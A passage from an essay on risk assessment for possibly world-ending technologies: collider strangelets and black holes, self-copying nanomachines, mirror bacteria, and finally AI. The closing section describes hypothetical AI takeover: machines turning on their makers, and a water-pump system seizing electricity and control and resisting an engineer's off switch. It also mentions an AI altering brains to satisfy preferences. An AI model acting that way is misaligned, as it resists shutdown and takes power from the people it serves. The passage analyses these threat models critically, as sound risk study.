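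The two groups dealt with this differently. The panel argued that some strangelets would be moving slowly even if they were produced on the Moon, and allowed for only one in a million surviving. That leaves 10²² of the 10²⁸ collisions as evidence. Since none of them destroyed the Moon, the chance of disaster per collision is below about one in 10²². Over RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions, the chance is therefore below about 2 × 10⁻¹¹, or 1 in 50 billion.

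Dar and colleagues instead assumed the worst case, that collisions make strangelets only at the midpoint speed, so that none on the Moon would survive. They therefore considered cosmic rays that collide head-on in space, as particles do in a collider. Slow strangelets from these collisions would drift in the gas between the stars until the gas collapsed into new stars. If each collision makes a dangerous strangelet with probability *p*, there would be about 10¹⁶ × *p* strangelets for every star over ten billion years, and each affected star would blow up in something like a supernova. A typical galaxy has 25 billion stars and at most about five supernovae in a thousand years. Astronomers would notice if strangelets raised that rate by half, so *p* must be less than about 10⁻¹⁹. RHIC would make 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year, so its chance of making a dangerous strangelet would be less than about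 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year.

The table lists the main bounds for RHIC. The Moon figures come from the panel and the star figures from Dar and colleagues. The last column shows each ten-year bound multiplied by six billion people, roughly the world's population at the time.

| Evidence and assumption | Bound over ten years | Bound per year | Expected deaths at the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon: iron hitting iron, at the older accelerator's energy | 1 in 50 billion | 1 in 500 billion | 0.12 |
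| Moon: gold-like nuclei hitting iron, same energy | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 5 million | 12,000 |
| Moon: iron hitting iron, at RHIC's energy | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million | 60,000 |
| Moon: gold-like nuclei hitting iron, at RHIC's energy | none | none | no limit |
| Stars: strangelets destroy them quickly | 1 in 50 million | 1 in 500 million | 120 |
| Stars: strangelets destroy them very slowly | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 5 million | 12,000 |

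Posner and Parson differ on whether the panel's figures cover one year or ten. The panel's paper defines its probability as that of a single dangerous event over the machine's whole life, which the panel took to be ten years. Posner therefore correctly converted the panel's limit of 1 in 500,000 to 1 in 5 million a year. But that was only one of several limits, and the panel preferred one 100,000 times lower.

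The strongest bounds come from the cosmic-ray collisions least like RHIC's. Cosmic rays contain about 100,000 times more iron than gold-like nuclei, and slower particles are much more common than faster ones, so substituting iron for gold and lower energies for higher ones gives plenty of collisions to count. Without these substitutions, the Moon gives no bound. The panel thought them reasonable because they expected lower energies to be more likely to make strangelets, and they calculated that the same substitutions would improve the star bound to 10⁻²¹.

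### Kent's 120 deaths

Kent's main objection was that the bound Dar and colleagues had called "safe and stringent" still allowed 120 expected deaths (a 2 in 100 million chance of killing six billion people). He argued that this risk is at least as bad as 120 certain deaths, since people generally dislike large risks. He thought it clear that no government would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 bystanders.

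They had also written that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. Kent pointed out that this misreads their own result, because if the true yearly chance of disaster were 1 in 500 million, a machine that ran that long would be more likely than not to destroy the Earth. The panel made a similar mistake in the first version of its paper, where it gave weaker bounds than in the final one, up to 1 in 5,000 over ten years, and described even that as leaving "a comfortable margin of error".

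For comparison, Kent used the British rules for nuclear waste, which limited the yearly chance of killing about five people to one in a million. The same standard applied to six billion people requires a yearly chance of extinction below about 10⁻¹⁵, some two million times lower than Dar and colleagues' main bound. If future generations count as well, Kent's rough figure falls to 10⁻²².

Some people had told Kent that an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction from an asteroid, perhaps one in a billion a year. Kent disagreed, writing that the fact that everybody dies eventually would not excuse an industry that killed another 10,000 people a year. He was more receptive to the criticism that he had left out the benefits of the experiment. He agreed that benefits might justify a risk, but said the laboratory should then have argued that the risk was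 worth taking, when it had instead called the risk negligible.

Alvaro De Rújula, one of the three physicists behind the star argument, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. His objection has some force because an upper bound is not an estimate and the true chance may be far smaller, but it does not answer Kent. The panel held that known physics excludes the disaster, and added that the assumptions needed to escape the Moon and star bounds do not make a dangerous strangelet more likely. Kent himself says the risk is exactly zero if current theory is correct. The 120 deaths are therefore an upper limit rather than a forecast. They show that the cosmic-ray evidence alone was not strong enough to justify running the machine, and that the decision depended on confidence in the theory.

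According to Kent, the panel first said that cosmic rays gave "ample reassurance", and the government approved RHIC based on that version. After Kent criticized the claim, the panel withdrew it and relied on theory instead, but he knew of no effort to seek approval again or to tell the press. In October 2002, Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the original paper.

Kent also criticised the bounds themselves. He argued that to claim a chance below 1 in 50 million, physicists must be at least that confident in every assumption behind it. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000) he played devil's advocate and looked for assumptions that might fail. If a strangelet lived longer than a millionth of a second but less than a million years, one made at RHIC could start consuming the Earth, while one made in space would decay before it reached a star.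 Strangelets in space might also become harmless by absorbing hydrogen, the main element they would meet there. A positively charged strangelet would be harmless in a laboratory wall, but space agencies sometimes send old laboratory equipment towards the Sun, where pressure might force the strangelet together with other nuclei. These exceptions are unlikely, but even a one in a million chance of one is larger than the risk that the bound supposedly excludes.

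### Black holes, and an assurance that lasted two years

In 1999 the panel had spent little time on black holes. It calculated the strength of gravity in a collision on a scale where 1 means a black hole, and got 10⁻²² even when it assumed that all the energy was squeezed into the smallest possible space. A second measure, for quantum effects of gravity, came to 10⁻³⁴. The panel called values anywhere near 1 on the second scale "a pipe dream" for the foreseeable future.

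Both numbers assume that gravity is as weak at tiny distances as in everyday life. In the late 1990s theorists began to take seriously the idea that space has extra dimensions too small to notice. Gravity would then seem weak because it spreads into them, and it could be far stronger at very short range. In 2001 Savas Dimopoulos and Greg Landsberg, among others, considered what this would mean for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which CERN was building near Geneva. If the extra dimensions were the right size, the LHC might make microscopic black holes. The 1999 calculation contained no arithmetical mistake, but Johnson's later article, *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), notes that advances in string theory had undermined the assumptions behind Wilczek's assurance.

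Physicists expected the black holes to vanish at once, so they were not alarmed. Stephen Hawking had shown in the 1970s that black holes should radiate energy and evaporate, and one this small would vanish in about 10⁻²⁷ seconds. But nobody had seen Hawking radiation, and Dimopoulos and Landsberg suggested using the collider to test for it. Critics asked why the safety of the Earth should depend on a theory that the machine might be testing, and some of them went to court. According to *The Black Hole Case*, CERN relied on evaporation in its 2003 safety study and had moved to an argument based on cosmic rays by 2008.

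Giddings and Mangano made the new argument in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008). They first defended Hawking's result, which physicists have since derived in several independent ways. More generally, quantum theory implies that a heavy object will decay unless a conservation law protects it, and no known law protects these black holes. They then supposed that all this was wrong and the black holes were stable.

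The first fallback argument relied on electric charge. Colliding quarks would usually leave a black hole charged. If cosmic rays made charged black holes, ordinary electric forces would slow and trap them inside the Earth or the Sun, and both have survived billions of years of cosmic-ray bombardment. A black hole could be an exception only if it lost its charge. But the process of losing charge follows from the same quantum principles as Hawking radiation, so it is difficult to see how one could happen without the other.

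Giddings and Mangano then considered the possibility that the black holes were both stable and neutral. To make the heaviest black hole the LHC could produce, a cosmic ray needs at least 10⁸ times the rest energy of a proton, and the black hole keeps most of the cosmic ray's momentum. If neutral, it would pass straight through the Earth, whereas a few of those made in a collider might be slow enough to stay. The Earth's survival therefore doesn't show that neutral black holes from a collider would be harmless. They turned instead to white dwarfs, which are burnt-out stars, and neutron stars, which are denser still, because both are dense enough to stop the fast black holes.

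How fast a trapped black hole grows depends on the distance at which gravity changes from its strong short-range form to the ordinary one. If that distance is below about 20 billionths of a meter, a black hole inside the Earth would grow too slowly to matter before the Sun dies. A larger distance could put the Earth in danger sooner. But at any distance above about 1.5 billionths of a meter, black holes would destroy white dwarfs well before the stars reached the ages astronomers observe. Every distance is therefore either too small to endanger the Earth or ruled out by the white dwarfs we see. Giddings and Mangano assumed the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest possible growth in the stars.

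This is much better protection than the 1999 assurance, because several separate things have to be wrong before anyone is in danger. But it depends on few stars. The researchers needed white dwarfs of the right mass, with magnetic fields weak enough to let cosmic rays through, and Johnson counts eight. The reviewers were also close to the project, although Kent had asked for experts with no stake in the experiments. Mangano worked at CERN and co-wrote both the white-dwarf study and CERN's official safety review, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues' *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008), which cites the study.

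One physicist, Rainer Plaga, publicly disagreed. His paper, *On the potential catastrophic risk from metastable quantum-black holes produced at particle colliders* (2008), used a model by Roberto Casadio and Benjamin Harms in which small black holes behave differently than Hawking predicted. Plaga complained that Giddings and Mangano had not cited this model. They replied within weeks, in *Comments on claimed risk from metastable black holes* (2008), that his scenario was inconsistent. Plaga revised his paper but kept his objection. Nearly all physicists sided with Giddings and Mangano, but a judge or a minister could not easily have decided between the two sides.

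### When the argument itself is wrong

A safety report can give a tiny probability and still contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out how much this possibility matters. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the safety argument is sound. The catastrophe can happen in two ways, with the argument sound or with it unsound. Since exactly one of these must be the case, the total probability is the sum:

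P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The upright line means "given that". A report supplies only P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe if its own reasoning holds.

Suppose the report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, if its argument is sound. The argument looks excellent, so a reader gives it only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. A catastrophe would be unlikely even then, so the reader puts the chance of one, given a flaw, at one in a thousand too. The risk if the argument is sound contributes almost exactly one in a billion to the total, and the risk from a flaw adds 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The total is about a thousand times the report's figure, and lowering that figure further would change almost nothing because nearly all of the total comes from the possibility of error.

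One in a thousand is a reasonable estimate of how often scientists get things wrong. Ord and colleagues cite a study which estimated that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred medical papers if all journals received the scrutiny that the leading ones get. The error rate in physics may be lower, but the argument from exploding stars has about thirty steps. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument has about a 0.3 per cent chance of failing, which is far larger than the risk the argument was meant to bound.

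Errors can lie in the calculation, in the model or in the underlying theory. Bomb designers made a serious modelling error in 1954, less than a decade after the secret report on burning air. They expected the Castle Bravo test to release the energy of 4 to 8 million tons of TNT, but it released 15 million because they had left out the contribution of one form of lithium. Fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The change in the theory of gravity after 1999 is a milder example of an error in the underlying theory, since the old assurance failed but nobody was harmed.

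The RHIC safety case had a flaw, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom identified in 2005, after the machine had run for five years. Even if planets were often destroyed, anyone alive to think about it would be on a planet that had survived, so the Earth's long survival cannot by itself show that such disasters are rare. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this by using estimates of when planets form. If disasters were common, most observers should be on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed rather late. Their corrected bound of less than one in a trillion a year was reassuring, but it relied on another model that could be wrong.

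Ord and colleagues then applied the formula to the LHC. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths in a population of 6.5 billion, the total chance of disaster must be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the safety argument had only one chance in 10,000 of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They thought nobody had justified a probability that low, and they wanted more work done before the safety report was treated as final.

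The disagreement is really about that final number, and Ord and colleagues' case is weaker there. A flaw in a proof of safety is not evidence of danger. Even if the white-dwarf calculation were wrong, a disaster would still require black holes to form at that energy, fail to evaporate, lose their charge and grow quickly. A physicist could reasonably put the chance of all this far below 0.15 per cent, and Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what the value should be. The formula therefore cannot show that the LHC was too dangerous, but it does show that a reported risk of one in a billion should not be taken at face value. They estimate that even a reader who thinks their method is 90 per cent likely to be wrong should raise that figure about a hundredfold.

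Ord and colleagues recommend adding independent arguments. If three arguments each have a 1 per cent chance of failing, and the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is one in a million. Real arguments usually share some physics, so the actual gain is smaller. Ord and colleagues praise the LHC study for combining arguments in this way. They also recommend that one team try to assess the risk objectively while a second team of devil's advocates tries to show a danger, a role Kent had taken on alone.

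### What the machines have shown since

RHIC began colliding gold nuclei in 2000 and ran experiments for about 25 years. The LHC has collided beams since 2009, with long breaks for repairs and upgrades. By late 2026 neither had caused a disaster, and physicists looking for microscopic black holes at the LHC had found none.

The years of safe operation are very weak statistical evidence of safety. A collider with an 11 per cent chance of destroying the world each year would still get through 25 years about one time in twenty. The record therefore rules out only enormous risks, which nobody had seriously proposed. Even this overstates the evidence because, as Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out, nobody would be around to record a failure.

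The lack of any observed accident is also weaker evidence against slow disasters. In the slow scenario considered by Dar and colleagues, a strangelet could take hundreds of millions of years to consume the Earth. A slowly growing black hole might also go unnoticed for a very long time. The case against these disasters still rests on observations of stars and on theory.

Years of safe operation at one accelerator are also only partial evidence that the next one is safe. Lead nuclei at the LHC were to collide at about 30 times RHIC's energy, and natural collisions at that energy are much rarer. Dar and colleagues calculated that their safety margin would shrink by a factor of about 50,000. With a similar number of collisions a year, their bound of 1 in 500 million becomes roughly 1 in 10,000. They advised improving the argument before the LHC started, and noted that accepting evidence from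 iron nuclei in place of lead would recover the loss many times over.

The measurements from these experiments are more useful than the fact that we survived them. Experiments before RHIC had shown that clumps of particles become rarer as the collision energy rises, which is why the panel thought the older machines were more likely than RHIC to make strangelets. One of those experiments, at CERN, had collected as many collisions as RHIC would make in 100 years. If the panel was right about energy, the CERN experiment was more dangerous than RHIC, and it had ended before anyone wrote to *Scientific American*.

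## Nanotechnology: the fear of machines that copy themselves

Physicists could assess the risk of a collider by comparing its collisions with those that cosmic rays cause on the Moon. They had no similar check for the self-copying machine that the American engineer Eric Drexler described in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, because nothing like it existed. People have had to base their arguments about its danger on designs and calculations, and more recently on what they know about bacteria.

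### Drexler's assembler

Drexler wanted to build objects by placing molecules precisely with a molecular assembler, a factory smaller than a living cell. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reprints his description. A box supports a stubby robot arm about a hundred atoms long, and conveyors bring molecules to the arm. A device behind the box follows instructions on a tape to set the arm's movements and tools. The arm pushes each molecule into place, where it bonds chemically to the unfinished object.

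If the tape holds the instructions for the assembler itself, the assembler can build a copy. Drexler assumed that the whole machine, including several arms and a simple computer, would contain a billion atoms. He also assumed that it could place a million atoms a second, about the rate at which a fast enzyme handles molecules. Copying would then take 1,000 seconds, or roughly 17 minutes, which is about as long as some bacteria take to divide.

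Drexler hoped that assemblers would make almost anything cheaply and cleanly, but in a passage that Freitas and Merkle quote, he also warned that tough artificial "bacteria" could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". He thought a simple laboratory accident might be enough to start this. People in the field named it the "grey goo" problem. Freitas and Merkle trace the fear back to writers of the 1910s, but Drexler added a design specific enough for other people to do calculations with.

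### From one machine to the whole biosphere

Robert Freitas's *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (April 2000) estimated that a basic self-copying machine would need at least 70 million atoms and weigh about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms. After *n* doublings, one machine becomes 2ⁿ machines, with a total mass of 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ × 2ⁿ kilograms. The table combines this mass with Drexler's copying time of 1,000 seconds.

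| Doublings | Time since release | Total mass |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 10 hours | 0.1 milligrams |
| 60 | 16 hours 40 minutes | 2 kilograms |
| 80 | 22 hours | 2,000 tonnes |
| 99 | 27 hours 30 minutes | 1 billion tonnes |
| 109 | 30 hours 20 minutes | 1.1 trillion tonnes |

The last figure is about equal to Freitas's estimate of all the carbon in living things. For more than half of the 30 hours, the machines would together weigh less than a bag of potatoes. Freitas thought that a machine designed only to copy itself might do so in 100 seconds, which would cut the total to three hours. He estimated about two hours, because he assumed that each new part could start work before the rest of its machine was finished.

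The size of the leak makes little difference. Releasing 1,000 machines instead of one would skip only ten doublings, so the catastrophe would come less than three hours sooner. Halving a leak of poison roughly halves the harm, but a laboratory has to prevent every leak of a replicator that can survive in the open.

### What would slow the machines down

The table's figures are for machines that never run short of food or overheat. Freitas called the disaster "global ecophagy", meaning the eating of the environment, and worked out what would limit it.

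Most rock contains too little usable energy to power self-copying machines. Their main target would be living things, which supply both carbon and fuel. Some ingredients would still be scarce. The designs available in 2000 contained much more sulfur than living things do, and collecting enough of it might make copying up to 41 times slower.

The machines would also have to travel. If they drifted on the wind at 10 meters a second, they would need about a month to cover the Earth from a single starting point, but only 40 minutes from a million evenly spaced points. Since an accident would probably start in one place, distance gives much more protection against a mistake than against a planned attack.

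Heat sets the tightest limit on how fast the machines could copy themselves. Freitas assumed that building one kilogram of machine would release about 100 million joules. The last doubling would produce half of all the machines, and therefore half of the heat. By his figures, if that doubling took 100 seconds, the machines would heat the Earth tens of thousands of times faster than the Sun does and burn the material they were consuming. Even if it took twelve days, the Earth's surface would reach the boiling point of water. To keep the warming to about 4°C, which Freitas considered close to what climate scientists would notice at once, the machines would need about 20 months to finish.

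Slower machines could avoid detection in temperature records, but they would take many years, and plants might grow back as fast as the machines ate them. Freitas estimated that the machines would have to remove between 0.4 and 10 per cent of all living matter each year to outpace regrowth. He recommended that satellites watch the Earth's whole surface for unexplained hot spots.

The 20 months of warning is reassuring only if two assumptions hold. The first is that the machines are fairly wasteful, as the figure of 100 million joules implies. Drexler thought that a machine might, in theory, need only a thousandth as much energy, in which case the last doubling could take 17 minutes without boiling the oceans. Freitas answered that nobody knew how to design such a machine, and that even living cells, after billions of years of evolution, use hundreds of times more energy than Drexler's minimum.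 Freitas also assumed that the defenders would have nanomachines as advanced as the ones they were fighting, and the warning would help much less if they didn't.

One of Freitas's own variations gives far less warning. He imagined airborne machines that run on sunlight and take carbon from the air. If they started out evenly spread, they could block the Sun completely in about two days. Existing instruments would detect them once they had blocked 1 per cent of the light, which would leave three and a half hours to respond. Better dust monitors might extend that to about half a day. Freitas thought such machines would be very difficult to build, since they could use little except the few elements common in air.

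He did not expect any of these disasters to happen purely by accident. Engineers would need years of deliberate work to make a machine that could digest every kind of living thing. He thought simpler machines might be a nearer danger, such as ones that ate only asphalt and tire rubber and spread between roads on passing cars. He still wanted an immediate international moratorium on experiments with machines that forage for themselves, but would have let computer simulations continue.

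### The argument over fingers

Freitas assumed that somebody could build an assembler, but Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, thought it was impossible. Smalley was a leading advocate of government funding for nanotechnology, and he feared that frightening stories would cost the field public support. He had some reason to worry. Hughes (2007), in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, recounts that Bill Joy's call in 2000 to relinquish such technologies alerted many campaign groups, and that one of them, ETC, called for a moratorium on all nanotechnology research.

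*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduces four letters between the two men. Their dispute began with a 2001 article in which Smalley argued that an assembler would need tiny fingers to control each atom in a reaction. He said the fingers would also be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to fit into the available space and too sticky to let go. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, which enzymes do not need to bring molecules together. His assembler would move whole molecules into position, and the atoms inside each molecule would stay attached to their neighbors.

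Smalley then asked where the enzymes would come from and what liquid they would work in. Known enzymes need water, so a machine that relied on them could not make anything unstable in water. It might produce something like wood or bone, but not steel or a silicon crystal. A machine that worked without water would need a kind of chemistry that chemists had failed to find for centuries.

Drexler said his factory would contain no enzymes. It would hold reactive molecules in exact positions without solvent, and would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping the wrong molecules apart. Smalley answered that pushing two molecules together usually produces some reaction, but seldom the one the chemist wants. He suspected that only "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably this way.

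Drexler and Smalley mainly disagreed about the length of that list, and their letters could not settle it. Smalley showed that nobody had a working method, but not that physics forbids one. Drexler had years of theoretical analysis but no machine. Smalley also accepted that a self-copying machine could work in water if it were a form of life, though he said it would have many weaknesses. His argument, if correct, therefore rules out a diamond-hard machine that consumes everything, but not a dangerous microbe.

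### A factory that stays on the desk

By the time of these letters, Drexler no longer thought that useful manufacturing needed free-living replicators. He and Chris Phoenix explained why in "Safe Exponential Manufacturing", published in the journal *Nanotechnology* in June 2004. They proposed a desktop nanofactory in which small devices would join molecules into parts and larger devices would join the parts into products, which could include another nanofactory. Production could still double repeatedly, but each factory would stay where its owner put it and depend on chemicals and power that people supplied, so it could not spread through the wild by consuming plants.

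The Institute of Physics, which publishes the journal, announced the paper under the headline *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004). Drexler still held that runaway replicators were possible in theory, but said nobody could build them with the tools of the time. A week later, in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) complained that the scare, which he had started, had distracted people from more serious matters, including strategic competition.

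If Phoenix and Drexler are right, the main danger is deliberate misuse. A manufacturer has no reason to make a machine that can forage, and adding that ability would be difficult, so a runaway replicator would almost certainly have been built on purpose. They wanted governments to prohibit such machines, but they were more worried about ordinary weapons, which nanofactories could produce quickly and in great numbers. In Posner's scheme, nanotechnology would then belong with bioterrorism rather than scientific accidents. *Nanotechnology as global catastrophic risk*, a chapter Phoenix later wrote with Mike Treder for Bostrom and Cirkovic's volume, concludes that most nanoscale technologies pose no significant risk of a global catastrophe but that molecular manufacturing might.

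Their argument depends on what manufacturers need, but other people may have other motives for building self-copying machines. Nobody needs computer viruses to run a business, but people write them anyway. The difficulty of building the machines is probably a better safeguard than the lack of a commercial reason to build them, at least until nanofactories make the engineering easier.

### What the British academies found, and what Posner did

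The British government had meanwhile asked the national academies of science and engineering, the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering, to study the whole field. Their joint report, *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004), appeared in July. The academies expected many benefits and called for public debate. Their most urgent concern was nanoparticles, which companies were already making. Researchers knew too little about how these particles affect health and the environment, so the academies asked for more research and for rules to limit exposure. They found no evidence in the scientific literature that self-replicating nanomachines were possible, and little sign that mainstream scientists wanted to make them.

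Posner's book came out four months later. The publisher's description, reproduced by Labyrinth Books, lists replicating nanomachines among several possible extinction events that "warrant serious thought". Posner set them aside as decades away, though Parson observes that he discussed such scenarios long enough to show his fondness for post-apocalyptic fiction.

Posner's timing on nanomachines has held up so far. Most of what people now call nanotechnology is chemistry and materials science, such as the fine particles in sunscreen and the fatty droplets that carry the RNA in some Covid-19 vaccines. Drexler had already renamed his goal "molecular manufacturing" to avoid confusion. Researchers can move single atoms with a very fine probe and fold DNA into planned shapes, but by late 2026 nobody had built a nanofactory or a general-purpose assembler that could copy itself.

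### Mirror bacteria

The nearest present danger of this kind is a mirror bacterium, a living thing that would work in water, as Smalley's argument would suggest. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right glove. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed units. A mirror bacterium would have all of these molecules reversed. It could not evolve from ordinary life, because evolution works in small steps and all the molecules would have to switch at once.

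In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should make a mirror bacterium, although some of them had long hoped to do so themselves. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) said that laboratories were probably at least ten years away from being able to make one.

Immune systems recognize germs partly by the shape of their molecules, so they may miss bacteria whose molecules are mirror images of the usual ones. Experiments have shown that the body has difficulty breaking mirror proteins into the fragments it uses to identify an invader, and that these proteins do not reliably trigger antibodies. Ordinary bacteria often enter the body through small breaks in the skin or gut, and the immune system clears them. If it could not clear mirror bacteria, they might multiply until they killed the person. Animals and plants could be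 vulnerable in similar ways.

Outside the lab, the viruses that attack ordinary bacteria also could not infect mirror bacteria, and many of the organisms that eat bacteria might not be able to digest them. Mirror bacteria would have a harder time finding food, since many nutrients have a handedness too. But Adamala and colleagues judged that many environments would have enough nutrients without handedness for mirror bacteria to grow.

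They gave no probability, but wrote that they could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans, and that most of them had been skeptical at first. The cosmic-ray argument has no natural equivalent here. Ordinary bacteria have not overrun the planet in billions of years because viruses, predators and immune systems have kept them in check. That history offers very little reassurance about a new microbe that most of these could not attack.

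Adamala and colleagues did not think biologists could make a mirror bacterium safe just by designing it to need a substance not found in nature. The bacterium might evolve to live without the substance, and people make mistakes even in high-containment laboratories. Once a safe version existed, somebody could also remove the safeguard fairly easily, or follow the published method and leave the safeguard out. In this respect bacteria are more dangerous than nanofactories, because a biologist has to take away an ability to live in the wild that the organism may already have, while an engineer would have to work hard to give a machine that ability.

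They also did not expect medicine to stop an outbreak. Mirror-image antibiotics and resistant crops might protect some people and farms, but nobody could deliver them to every ecosystem. They therefore recommended that no one create mirror organisms, even with safeguards, unless convincing evidence shows that the danger is small. They wanted funders to refuse such work and regulators to control a few essential steps, such as making a complete mirror genome. They asked for no new restrictions on research into individual mirror molecules, which may lead to longer-lasting drugs.

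The scientists planned meetings in Paris, Manchester and Singapore for 2025 to test their findings and discuss what to do. In 2025, UNESCO's bioethics committee also recommended a worldwide moratorium on creating mirror life. Two of the scientists later repeated the warning in Think Global Health and estimated that somebody could build a mirror bacterium within 10 to 30 years.

Posner had been willing to wait on nanomachines until people knew more, but the biologists wanted to act before anyone could create the danger. The most direct way to learn whether mirror bacteria can spread would be to make some, which is what the biologists want to prevent. Early restraint also required little sacrifice, because the expected benefits were small, chemists had other ways to make the useful molecules, and no company depended on the organism for its income. Scientists who agreed to stop were giving up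 a distant goal, so their example is only weak evidence that people would give up a profitable technology that already worked.

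## Artificial intelligence in the same class

The leading AI companies aim to build systems that can do anything a person can do, and they already earn money from their current systems. When Posner wrote in 2004, no such industry existed. He argued mostly from general reasoning and from a book by Ray Kurzweil.

### Posner's argument

In the passages that MIRI collected from the book, the argument has four steps:

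1. Robots with human intelligence may arrive fairly soon, in decades rather than centuries.
2. Machines that reach human intelligence will go on to exceed it.
3. A robot can be destructive without being conscious or having emotions.
4. Unless people program the robots carefully, they might turn on their makers. They may have as little use and regard for people as people have for other primates.

Posner took the second step from Kurzweil, and the best support for it comes from games. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) points out that in Go, AI went within a year from never winning a match against the worst human professionals to never losing one against the best. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so an AI can play itself millions of times and learn from every result. Running a company or planning a research program gives much slower and vaguer feedback.

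The third step is easier to accept, because simple programs that nobody thinks are conscious already cause unintended harm. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of the field, mentions the automated trading that contributed to a sudden stock market crash in 2010.

The fourth step relies on an analogy with how humans treat other animals. Posner wrote that people may turn out to be "the twenty-first century's chimpanzees", and Mises Daily's *Posner's Catastrophes, and Ours* (2006) quotes his list of what robots might do: "kill us, put us in zoos, or enslave us". Max Tegmark, the physicist who found a flaw in the Brookhaven safety case, now heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. He uses a similar image in The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025), where he asks whether the humans or the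 tigers are in the cages at a zoo. The analogy is good evidence that intelligence brings power, but weaker evidence about how a machine would use that power. Humans evolved while competing for food and territory, whereas developers can try to train a machine to behave differently. The danger therefore depends largely on whether anyone knows how to program it "carefully".

MIRI says that Posner discusses these risks "at some length", but reviewers at the time disagreed. Parson includes superintelligent machines among the risks that Posner "quickly dismisses". A January 2005 review on the Bayesian Investor blog, titled *Catastrophe* like the book, expresses regret that he gave AI little attention and suggests that a specialist in law and economics may have had little to offer on an engineering problem. These descriptions may both be fair, since Parson also mentions Posner's detailed and affectionate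 account of *The Matrix*, a film in which machines enslave humanity, and Posner seems to have spent more space on that scenario than on its likelihood.

MIRI was interested in the passages partly because Posner seemed to have worked independently of the philosopher Nick Bostrom and of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, whose ideas dominate the subject. He also appears not to have known of a dozen or so earlier writers, going back to the mathematician I. J. Good in 1970. Independent agreement is some evidence for a view, but the evidence is weaker here because Posner borrowed a central step from Kurzweil.

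### Rebellion, or a job without limits

MIRI finds that Posner differs from Bostrom and Yudkowsky in one major way. Posner feared that machines would become self-aware, reconsider their goals and refuse to be "bossed around by a dumber species". Bostrom and Yudkowsky thought that a powerful machine could be just as dangerous if its goals never changed, because more resources help with almost any goal and people need many of the same resources to live.

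Suppose a city gives a very capable AI system the job of keeping its water pumps running. In Posner's version, the system abandons the pumps and turns against the engineers, whom it has come to regard as its inferiors. In Bostrom and Yudkowsky's version, it never stops working on the pumps. Each extra power supply makes a breakdown less likely, and an engineer with an off switch could stop the pumps. Unless its goal sets a limit, the system therefore keeps taking electricity, machinery and control away from people. Sotala and Yampolskiy quote Yudkowsky's summary, in which the AI neither hates nor loves people, who are "made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

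This argument comes from standard microeconomics and applies only to a system that plans efficiently towards a goal it can always pursue a little further. A system that did its job to a fixed standard and then stopped would have much less reason to seize a power grid. The disagreement is partly over which kind of system developers will end up with.

The two fears call for different precautions. Someone who expects a rebellion would watch for self-awareness or resentment, and might feel safe with the pump system because it shows neither. To make it safe, engineers would have to give it a goal that allows for everything else people care about, which is very hard to write down. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe a machine programmed to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible. It might alter people's brains to make their desires easy to satisfy.

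Posner was probably closer to Bostrom than MIRI's contrast suggests. People endanger chimpanzees largely by clearing forests for timber and farmland, without any hostility. A robot with equally little regard for people would be indifferent to them, which is what Bostrom and Yudkowsky feared. By writing "unless carefully programmed", Posner also attributed the danger to the robot's original instructions rather than to a later turn against people. He seems to have held both ideas, indifference and hostility, without separating them.

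### How far an AI system resembles a collider

If AI belongs in the same class as colliders, a government might ask an AI company for a safety assessment before it runs a new system, as Marburger did with his own laboratory. The Brookhaven physicists could use cosmic rays to put a bound on the risk, but superintelligence has no comparable natural record. *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world*, an article from AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, compares several such cases. It points out that no human has ever dealt with an intelligence more capable than all humans, and that the theory of intelligence is much less developed than nuclear physics. The nearest natural precedent is the one Posner chose, the rise of humans among the primates. It turned out badly for the other primates, which is not reassuring, though a single case is not enough to estimate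 a frequency.

AI also improves gradually, as companies release a long series of models, so people may see a problem while it is still small. But the safety record always comes from systems weaker than the next one. Physicists had a similar difficulty when they moved from Brookhaven to the Large Hadron Collider, though they could calculate how much weaker their bound on the risk became. Nobody knows how to do that calculation from one AI model to the next.

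Gradual progress in AI may also never reach a point at which someone has to give permission, whereas a collider has a first day of operation, which a director or a judge can postpone. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe a sudden route to disaster, in which AI rapidly becomes far more numerous or intelligent, and a gradual one, in which businesses and governments hand over more and more decisions until they can no longer easily replace the machines.

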